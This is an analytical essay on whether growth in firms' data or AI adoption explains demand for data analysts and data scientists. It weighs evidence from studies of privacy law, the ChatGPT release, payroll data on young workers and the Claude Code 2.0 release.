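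The number of analysts grew even though labour's share fell. The estimated number of AI analysts rose from 350 to 4,537 between 2015 and 2018, but this increase was only about 35 per cent of the growth in analysts. That implies roughly 12,000 additional analysts, nearly 8,000 of them conventional. The median observation was a firm with between three and four conventional analysts and no AI analysts.

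If AI created only the jobs that required AI skills, it explains about a third of the growth. In that case, the weak form of the AI explanation would be true for this industry and the strong form would be false. AI would explain more of the growth if the work of AI analysts also led firms to hire conventional analysts, and less if firms would otherwise have hired conventional analysts for some of the AI jobs.

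However, data doesn't necessarily explain the other two-thirds. Abis and Veldkamp think abundant data made conventional analysts more productive, but they estimate that most firms' data grew only modestly. Much of the growth in analysts came from an increase in the sample from 442 to 739 firms. Some of the added firms were new, and others were older firms hiring data workers for the first time.

### What the estimates assume

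Abis and Veldkamp's estimate of a firm's data stock can't independently explain its hiring, because they infer the stock from the number of data managers and choose its starting level to fit the firm's later hiring decisions. The method is reasonable for their purpose, which was to estimate how firms combine data and labour. They also state that causation runs both ways in their model, since having AI analysts leads a firm to gather data and having data leads it to hire AI analysts.

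The keywords cause a particular problem for data scientists, because "data scientist" and "data science" are both on the AI list. One of their examples is an advertisement by the investment firm Two Sigma, which they class as AI because it contains ten matches with that list. Nine of the ten are "data scientist" or "data science", and the other is "machine learning". An advertisement for a data scientist who mostly runs conventional statistics could easily count as AI too, so the 35 per cent may be too high.

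The model also assumes that wages equal what the last worker adds, which Abis and Veldkamp defend by pointing out that finance is a competitive labour market. It further assumes that doubling both data and analysts exactly doubles the knowledge produced. The model leaves out computers, so it attributes their returns to data and labour. If AI analysts need more computing power than conventional ones, part of the difference between α and γ is a return to computers.

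### Privacy law as a test

A better test would use an outside event that changed firms' access to data without changing what AI could do. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is close to such an event. It made holding personal data more expensive by requiring firms to secure the data, keep records of how they use it and delete it on request. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

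Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, measured the effect with the records of a large cloud provider. They compared about 16,000 firms that used only European data centres with a similar number that used only American ones, estimating

log(Y) = b₁ × (European firm, first year of the law) + b₂ × (European firm, second year) + firm effect + time effect + error

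where Y is the firm's storage, its computing or the ratio between them. The time effect could differ by industry and by how much the firm had used the cloud before the law.

| European firms relative to American firms | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Data stored | −12.9% | −25.7% |
| Computing | −7.8% | −15.4% |
| Data per unit of computing | −7.2% | −13.1% |

(These are coefficients on logarithms. The exact fall in data in the second year is about 23 per cent.)

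European firms may still have stored more data each year, but their storage grew more slowly than that of American firms. Storage had followed similar trends in the two groups before the law, which makes other causes less likely. Relative to American firms, storage fell most in manufacturing, by 40 per cent, compared with 25 per cent in software and 18 per cent in other services. Firms could have moved data to another provider or onto their own machines, but Demirer and colleagues found similar results for firms that used only the provider studied and for start-ups, which seldom have their own machines.

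Computing fell because data and computing are hard to substitute for each other. Demirer and colleagues estimate that if data became 10 per cent more expensive relative to computing, firms would reduce their ratio of data to computing by only 3 to 4 per cent. They also estimate that computing makes up 77 per cent of the combined cost of the two, which is a reason to worry about the absence of computers from Abis and Veldkamp's model.

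The fall in computing also means that the law doesn't perfectly separate the effect of data access from the effect of AI use. The law didn't affect AI technology itself, but firms with less data and less computing may have used less AI. A fall in data hiring after the law would therefore show the total effect of data access, including any part that came from reduced AI use.

### Did the law reduce data hiring?

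Demirer and colleagues measure storage and computing, not staff. The closest evidence on hiring comes from *Tracing Out International Data Flow* (Quan, 2023), which examines American companies that sell in Europe. Quan reports that the law lowered demand for data scientists, data engineers, software engineers and machine learning engineers at data-intensive companies with European business. These companies had the same technology available before and after the law, so the drop in demand is evidence that data access matters for hiring.

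This evidence doesn't separate the effect of data on hiring demand from the effect of AI, because demand for machine learning engineers fell too. Data-intensive companies also shifted their sales away from Europe, with the European share falling by about 8 per cent, from roughly 16 to 15 per cent of sales. This shift may have reduced their need for technical staff.

Another difficulty is that Quan ranks how data-intensive companies are partly by the share of their job advertisements before 2018 that asked for AI or data management skills, and partly by their patents. A company that ranks high because of a burst of data hiring would tend to hire fewer data staff afterwards, even without the European law. The natural comparison would be with equally data-intensive companies that have no European sales.

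Privacy law also creates jobs, which can hide a fall in analysis work. Koutroumpis, Ravasan and Tarannum (2023), in *(Under) Investment in Cyber Skills and Data Protection Enforcement*, studied two British reforms, one of which brought in the GDPR. In the industries where the regulator was most active, the share of job advertisements listing cybersecurity skills rose by 26 per cent after the first reform and by up to 52 per cent after the second. At the firm level, only data-intensive firms showed a clear response.

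Many of the new jobs had titles that a careless researcher could mistake for data analysis. Openings for "privacy analysts" on Indeed more than doubled in four years, according to Fortune (2019). The Conference Board, a business research group, found that employers who asked for GDPR skills mostly wanted information security analysts, lawyers and computer systems managers. City A.M.'s *May's GDPR deadline caused a hiring boom* quoted a recruiter who saw a shortage of people in London to "manage data".

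A staff-based measure of data could rise when a firm's data shrinks. The keywords that Abis and Veldkamp use for data managers include "data privacy", "data security" and "security engineer". If a European firm deleted old customer records in 2018 and recruited two people to protect the rest, it would appear to have gained data, while its cloud provider's records would show the loss.

A more convincing study would link those cloud records to advertisements for data scientists and data analysts, leaving out privacy and security jobs. It would compare four groups of firms before and after May 2018. With invented figures:

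| Change in data advertisements | Data-heavy firms | Data-light firms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | +5% | +12% | −7 points |
| United States | +20% | +15% | +5 points |

The law's effect is −7 − 5 = −12 points. Comparing data-heavy with data-light firms removes anything that affected all European employers, and subtracting the American difference removes anything that affected data-heavy firms everywhere, such as better AI. If the same comparison showed that storage fell by 24 points, 10 per cent less data would lower data hiring by about 5 per cent. This estimate is valid only if the law affected these jobs through data alone, so the researchers would also have to account for lost sales.

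Studies of jobs would need to count firms that closed or never opened, because a study of surviving firms would miss their jobs. Koutroumpis and colleagues found that, in the most exposed British industries, the reforms lowered the rate of firm entry by up to 12 per cent and raised the rate of exit by up to 13 per cent.

### A rival to AI, or a precondition for it?

Splitting the European firms by whether they used AI before 2018 would help show whether data affects demand for analysts independently of AI. It does if firms without AI also cut their hiring of analysts when data became more expensive. If only the AI users cut hiring, data matters mainly because AI needs it.

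Existing evidence suggests that growth in firms' data could explain rising demand for some kinds of work, namely reporting and conventional statistics, without AI adoption. Factories were basing decisions on data by 2010 without needing machine learning, and investment firms with no AI analysts employed conventional analysts. Data analysts do more of this work than data scientists do, so data growth is a stronger alternative to AI as an explanation of demand for analysts than of demand for data scientists.

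A firm needs data to build its own predictive models. In investment management, firms with more data were more likely to hire AI analysts. Suppose cheaper storage leads a bank to keep ten years of card payments instead of one, and the longer record makes it worthwhile to build a fraud model and hire two data scientists. Both the data and the AI caused those two jobs, since neither would have created them alone.

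A firm needs little data of its own to use a chatbot subscription, so differences in firms' data probably explain less about which firms adopt AI now than they did before 2022. Firms that want the chatbot to answer questions from their own records are an exception. Someone must first organize those records, and that person may well be a data engineer.

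## Event studies of new AI releases

The European privacy law changed firms' access to data on a date that no firm had chosen. The release of a new AI product similarly changes their access to AI on a date set by the AI company, whereas firms choose when to adopt AI, often while they are also raising money or recruiting. An *event study* compares firms or occupations that are more exposed to the product with less exposed ones, before and after its release.

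### How an event study works

Suppose, with invented numbers, that employers post 1,000 ads a month for exposed occupations and 1,000 for less exposed ones. A year after a release, they post 850 and 950. The 5 per cent fall in the less exposed occupations stands in for what would have happened to the exposed ones anyway, so the estimated effect is the other 10 percentage points. When exposure varies by degree, researchers estimate

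change in log postings = a + θ × exposure + controls + error

where a is the change common to all occupations and θ is the extra change for each unit of exposure.

The method assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the release. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check whether they followed the same trend beforehand. If exposed occupations were already losing 10 points a year relative to the others, the release may have changed nothing. Similar earlier trends support the assumption, but they can't rule out another shock that hit the same occupations at about the same time.

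θ also measures only a difference. If AI reduced postings by 5 per cent in every occupation, θ would be zero.

### Exposed occupations after ChatGPT

In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024) had a language model score 19,265 work tasks from the O*NET database. A task scored 1 if ChatGPT could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if that would require extra software, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's exposure is the average score of its tasks. Mean exposure across occupations was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.21.

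One study compared Lightcast postings before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, using data from January 2022 to August 2023. Occupations one standard deviation more exposed to AI had 8 per cent fewer postings after the release, and their hourly wages were 0.6 per cent lower. The pattern also appeared within firms, so it isn't explained only by exposed occupations being concentrated in struggling industries. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2026, still finds that exposed firms cut postings for exposed occupations.

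O*NET divides each occupation's tasks into core and supplemental ones. The fall in postings was about two-thirds larger, at roughly 13 per cent, for occupations whose exposure came entirely from core tasks. An analyst whose main duty is producing reports would therefore be at more risk than a manager who occasionally produces one.

Some occupations close to data work are highly exposed. Eisfeldt, Taska and colleagues (2025), in slides on the same study, score mathematicians at 0.86 and statistical assistants at 0.82, both among the ten highest. Statistical assistants are about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean, so extrapolating from the average relationship would imply about 22 per cent fewer postings for them (2.8 × 8), though this fall was not measured directly. Data scientists are not among the 20 most exposed occupations, all of which score 0.73 or more.

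The study can't compare data scientists with analysts because it averages the scores of detailed occupations that share an official code, and business intelligence analysts share one with data scientists. If AI can do much of an analyst's work but little of a data scientist's, the average won't show the difference.

Eisfeldt and colleagues also found that exposed firms' shares gained about 5 per cent relative to other firms' in the two weeks after the release, and that the gain was larger at firms with more data. Investors apparently expected generative AI to be more profitable when combined with data. They may not have expected firms to hire more people to handle the data, since a firm can also profit by employing fewer.

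### Young workers in exposed occupations

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), the best-known event study of generative AI, uses records from the payroll company ADP for millions of American workers. The August 2026 revision, which extends the data to June 2026, finds no widespread job loss but a growing gap among workers aged 22 to 25.

The summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), reports that young workers' employment fell by about 11 per cent from November 2022 in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19 per cent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap, which was 15 per cent in July 2025, arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people,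 not because more of them left. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where AI more often complements people's work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find that employment fell for young workers in occupations that rely on *codified knowledge*, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, and rose for experienced workers in occupations that rely on *tacit knowledge*, which comes with practice.

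Data work needs both codified knowledge, such as the rules of SQL, and tacit knowledge, such as knowing that one spring's billing records are wrong. Generative AI could therefore reduce demand for junior analysts and raise it for senior ones. This is an inference from other jobs, because the summary gives no separate figures for analysts at either level or for data scientists.

Other studies partly agree. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) describes work by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, who found that junior employment fell sharply at American firms that adopted AI relative to firms that didn't, while senior employment changed little. But they identify adopters by their recruitment for generative AI roles, so this measure of adoption, too, depends on hiring. By contrast, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report effects of less than 1 per cent in Denmark.

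### Interest rates and the technology slump

American interest rates were already rising when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and technology firms were cutting back after a hiring boom. According to Fortune (2026), Google economists blamed interest rates for the fall in young workers' employment, while other critics blamed overhiring by technology firms or distortions from remote work. The study of unemployment by Frank and colleagues supports the interest-rate explanation, since its apparent ChatGPT effect disappeared once the analysis allowed AI-exposed occupations to respond differently to interest rates.

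Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, reply that the occupations most exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to interest rates. Construction jobs, for example, are sensitive to rates but have little exposure to AI. The paper also splits occupations into a more and a less rate-sensitive half, and in both halves young workers in the most AI-exposed occupations did worse than average. However, its sensitivity figures cover fairly broad occupations and workers of all ages, so they could miss an effect specific to young recruits.

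They concede part of the objection about timing. When they control for changes in each firm's total employment, which removes the effect of a funding squeeze that hits all its staff equally, the decline becomes significant only in 2024. Other causes probably explain at least part of the earlier fall. The same caution applies to data jobs, because Indeed's technology postings were falling well before ChatGPT's release.

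The newest data strengthen the case in one respect, because the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. The gap also persists when technology firms and computer occupations are excluded, which is relevant to data scientists because most of them work outside the technology industry.

The revision also reports new reasons for doubt. The gap shrinks after controls for education, and some of the difference in trends began before generative AI was in wide use. The gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys, and the estimates that control for each firm's hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, not causal. The education result is the most relevant to data staff, who usually have degrees. If employers are hiring fewer graduates of every kind, a decline in data analysis jobs will look like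 an effect of AI even if AI has replaced none of that work.

### The release of Claude Code 2.0

A later release avoids the overlap with the 2022 slump. On 29 September 2025, the AI company Anthropic released version 2.0 of Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, together with a more capable model. Borri and colleagues studied what happened to job postings afterwards. They had no record of which firms used agents, so they inferred each firm's exposure from its share price:

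1. They obtained usage data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models. The data cover about two quadrillion *tokens*, the short pieces of text that models process, or roughly 2 per cent of the world total.
2. They classed tokens as *agentic* if the model's response ended by calling a software tool, for example to query a database or run code.
3. They calculated the weekly growth in agentic tokens.
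4. For each listed American firm, they estimated how its shares had moved with that growth over 26 weeks, after allowing for the stock market as a whole.

The last step is the regression

firm's weekly return = α + β × growth in agentic tokens + m × market return + error

where returns are measured above a safe interest rate. The firm's exposure is β, its *agentic beta*. A firm has a high beta if its shares tended to do unusually well in weeks when the use of agents grew quickly. For the event study, Borri and colleagues fixed each beta three days before the release, so that the market's reaction could not affect it.

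They linked the betas to 34.8 million Lightcast postings by 1,784 listed firms from January 2022 to July 2026. The outcome is the change in the logarithm of average monthly postings between July–September 2025 and the months after the release. They controlled for industry and nine firm characteristics, such as size, sales growth and recent share performance.

Firms with a beta one standard deviation higher had 4.73 per cent lower growth in postings over the next six months (margin of error about 1.6 to 7.8 per cent) and 4.33 per cent lower growth over nine months. In a simpler comparison over six months, average postings rose by about 1.4 per cent in the least exposed quarter of firms and fell by about 6.3 per cent in the most exposed quarter.

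The release changed how people used AI. Agentic tokens made up 8.5 per cent of OpenRouter's total in September 2025, 21.5 per cent in December and 76.8 per cent a year after the release. Exposed and less exposed firms didn't differ significantly in any month from January 2024 until the release, so earlier trends pass the usual check. But monthly postings are noisy, and the estimate for October 2025 has a margin of error of about 4 points either way. If the earlier months were equally imprecise, a gap almost as large as the main result could have gone undetected in any one of them, though a lasting gap would have been easier to detect.

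The next table shows which postings were affected. These estimates also control for each firm's exposure to AI use in general, which slightly reduces the overall estimate. An asterisk marks significance at the 5 per cent level.

| Type of posting | Difference in six-month growth for one standard deviation of exposure |
|---|---|
| All | −4.2%* |
| Junior | −5.0%* |
| Senior | −0.4% |
| Asks for 0–5 years' experience | −4.9%* |
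| Asks for 6 or more years' experience | +1.5% |
| Expects the worker to use AI tools | −0.2% |
| Doesn't mention using AI tools | −5.2%* |

Advertised wages did not fall. The concentration in non-senior jobs matches the findings on young workers, although the two studies use different data and AI releases.

Borri and colleagues report results for five broad groups of occupations and give no separate result for data jobs. Data scientists and analysts belong to "management, business, science, and arts", alongside teachers and nurses. Postings in that group grew 2.27 per cent more slowly for each standard deviation of exposure, compared with 2.80 per cent for production and transport jobs.

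That comparison is a reason for caution, because a coding agent can do much more of an analyst's work than of a lorry driver's. If AI affects postings through the tasks it can do, the effect should be larger for analysts. Borri and colleagues also divided postings by three published measures of how much of each occupation's work AI can do, and found no significant difference between more and less exposed occupations. Among industries, the estimated fall was largest in health and close to zero in technology and telecoms. They interpret this as a widespread effect, but it could equally mean that firms with high betas were growing more slowly for reasons unrelated to their staff's tasks.

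### Why a share price doesn't measure adoption

An agentic beta reflects how investors value a firm, so a firm can have a high one without using agents. A chip maker's shares may rise with agent use because it sells the hardware, a bank's because investors expect it to cut staff next year, and a fashionable software company's because investors buy anything connected with AI when enthusiasm is high. A firm that uses agents heavily will have a low beta if investors don't know about its use or had already allowed for it in the price.

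If investors already expect a firm to need fewer workers, its share price may also predict lower hiring regardless of what the new product does. Fixing the beta before the release excludes later news but not these earlier expectations. Each beta is estimated from at most 26 weekly observations, so other news in those weeks can easily affect it.

Borri and colleagues tested the measure against firms' later regulatory filings. Firms with a beta one standard deviation higher were 1.39 percentage points more likely to mention AI agents in their filings over the next six months, compared with an average of 5.5 per cent. The measure therefore contains some information about agents, but the difference is small, and firms that mention agents don't necessarily use them. The 4.73 per cent is best read as a difference between firms that investors associated with agents and firms that they didn't.

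### Has AI's effect on data work changed sign?

If predictive machine learning is a complement to data staff and generative AI is a substitute, a study that counts both as "AI" will report an average of two opposite effects:

estimated effect ≈ (1 − s) × p + s × g

Here p and g are the effects of predictive machine learning and generative AI, and s is the share of adopters in the study that use generative AI. For simplicity, assume each firm uses only one kind. Suppose p is +10 per cent and g is −5 per cent. The estimate is then +7 per cent if s is 20 per cent, and −2 per cent if s is 80 per cent. If s is two-thirds, the estimate is zero, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that AI has no effect on data jobs.

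The firm comparisons are consistent with the relationship between AI investment and technical employment changing from positive to negative, but they don't establish that it did. Technical staff grew along with AI investment in the earlier period, while the results for the generative AI period conflict, and none is specific to data scientists or analysts. Event studies can't test the relationship in the earlier period because predictive machine learning spread gradually, with no single release date like ChatGPT's.

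The sign may also depend more on the task than on the period. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) cites research on freelancing websites in which demand for writing and translation fell by 20 to 50 per cent after ChatGPT's release, while demand for machine learning programming and chatbot development held steady or grew. *Generative AI and Finance* (Eisfeldt and Schubert, 2025) reports that demand for AI skills in finance has grown rapidly since ChatGPT's release, even though financial occupations are highly exposed to the technology. An investment firm could therefore be recruiting data scientists to build AI tools while hiring fewer analysts to write reports.

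People already use AI for some data work. Extracting and transforming data made up about 19 per cent of the OpenRouter requests that Borri and colleagues classified between June and October 2026. Much of this is closer to a data engineer's or clerk's work than to an analyst's, and only 0.2 per cent of requests fell under "SQL and databases".

If generative AI mainly replaces routine analysis, it should hurt demand for analysts more than for data scientists, and for junior staff more than for senior staff. Indeed's figures suggest that data scientist postings did better than the rest of the data category after 2022, which fits the first prediction, but employers changing job titles could produce the same result. Evidence on young workers and non-senior postings in general supports the second prediction. No event study described here tests either prediction within the data occupations.

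One obstacle is that few postings are for data scientists. The firms that Borri and colleagues studied averaged 334 postings a month. If about one posting in a thousand is for a data scientist, as on Indeed, the average firm would post one every three months. The most exposed quarter of firms would together post roughly 140 a month, and the least exposed quarter about the same. Over six months, the difference in growth between the two groups would have to reach about 16 per cent to stand out from chance alone, twice the difference that Borri and colleagues found for all jobs. Even a collection of 34.8 million advertisements could therefore be too small to reveal a moderate effect on demand for data scientists.
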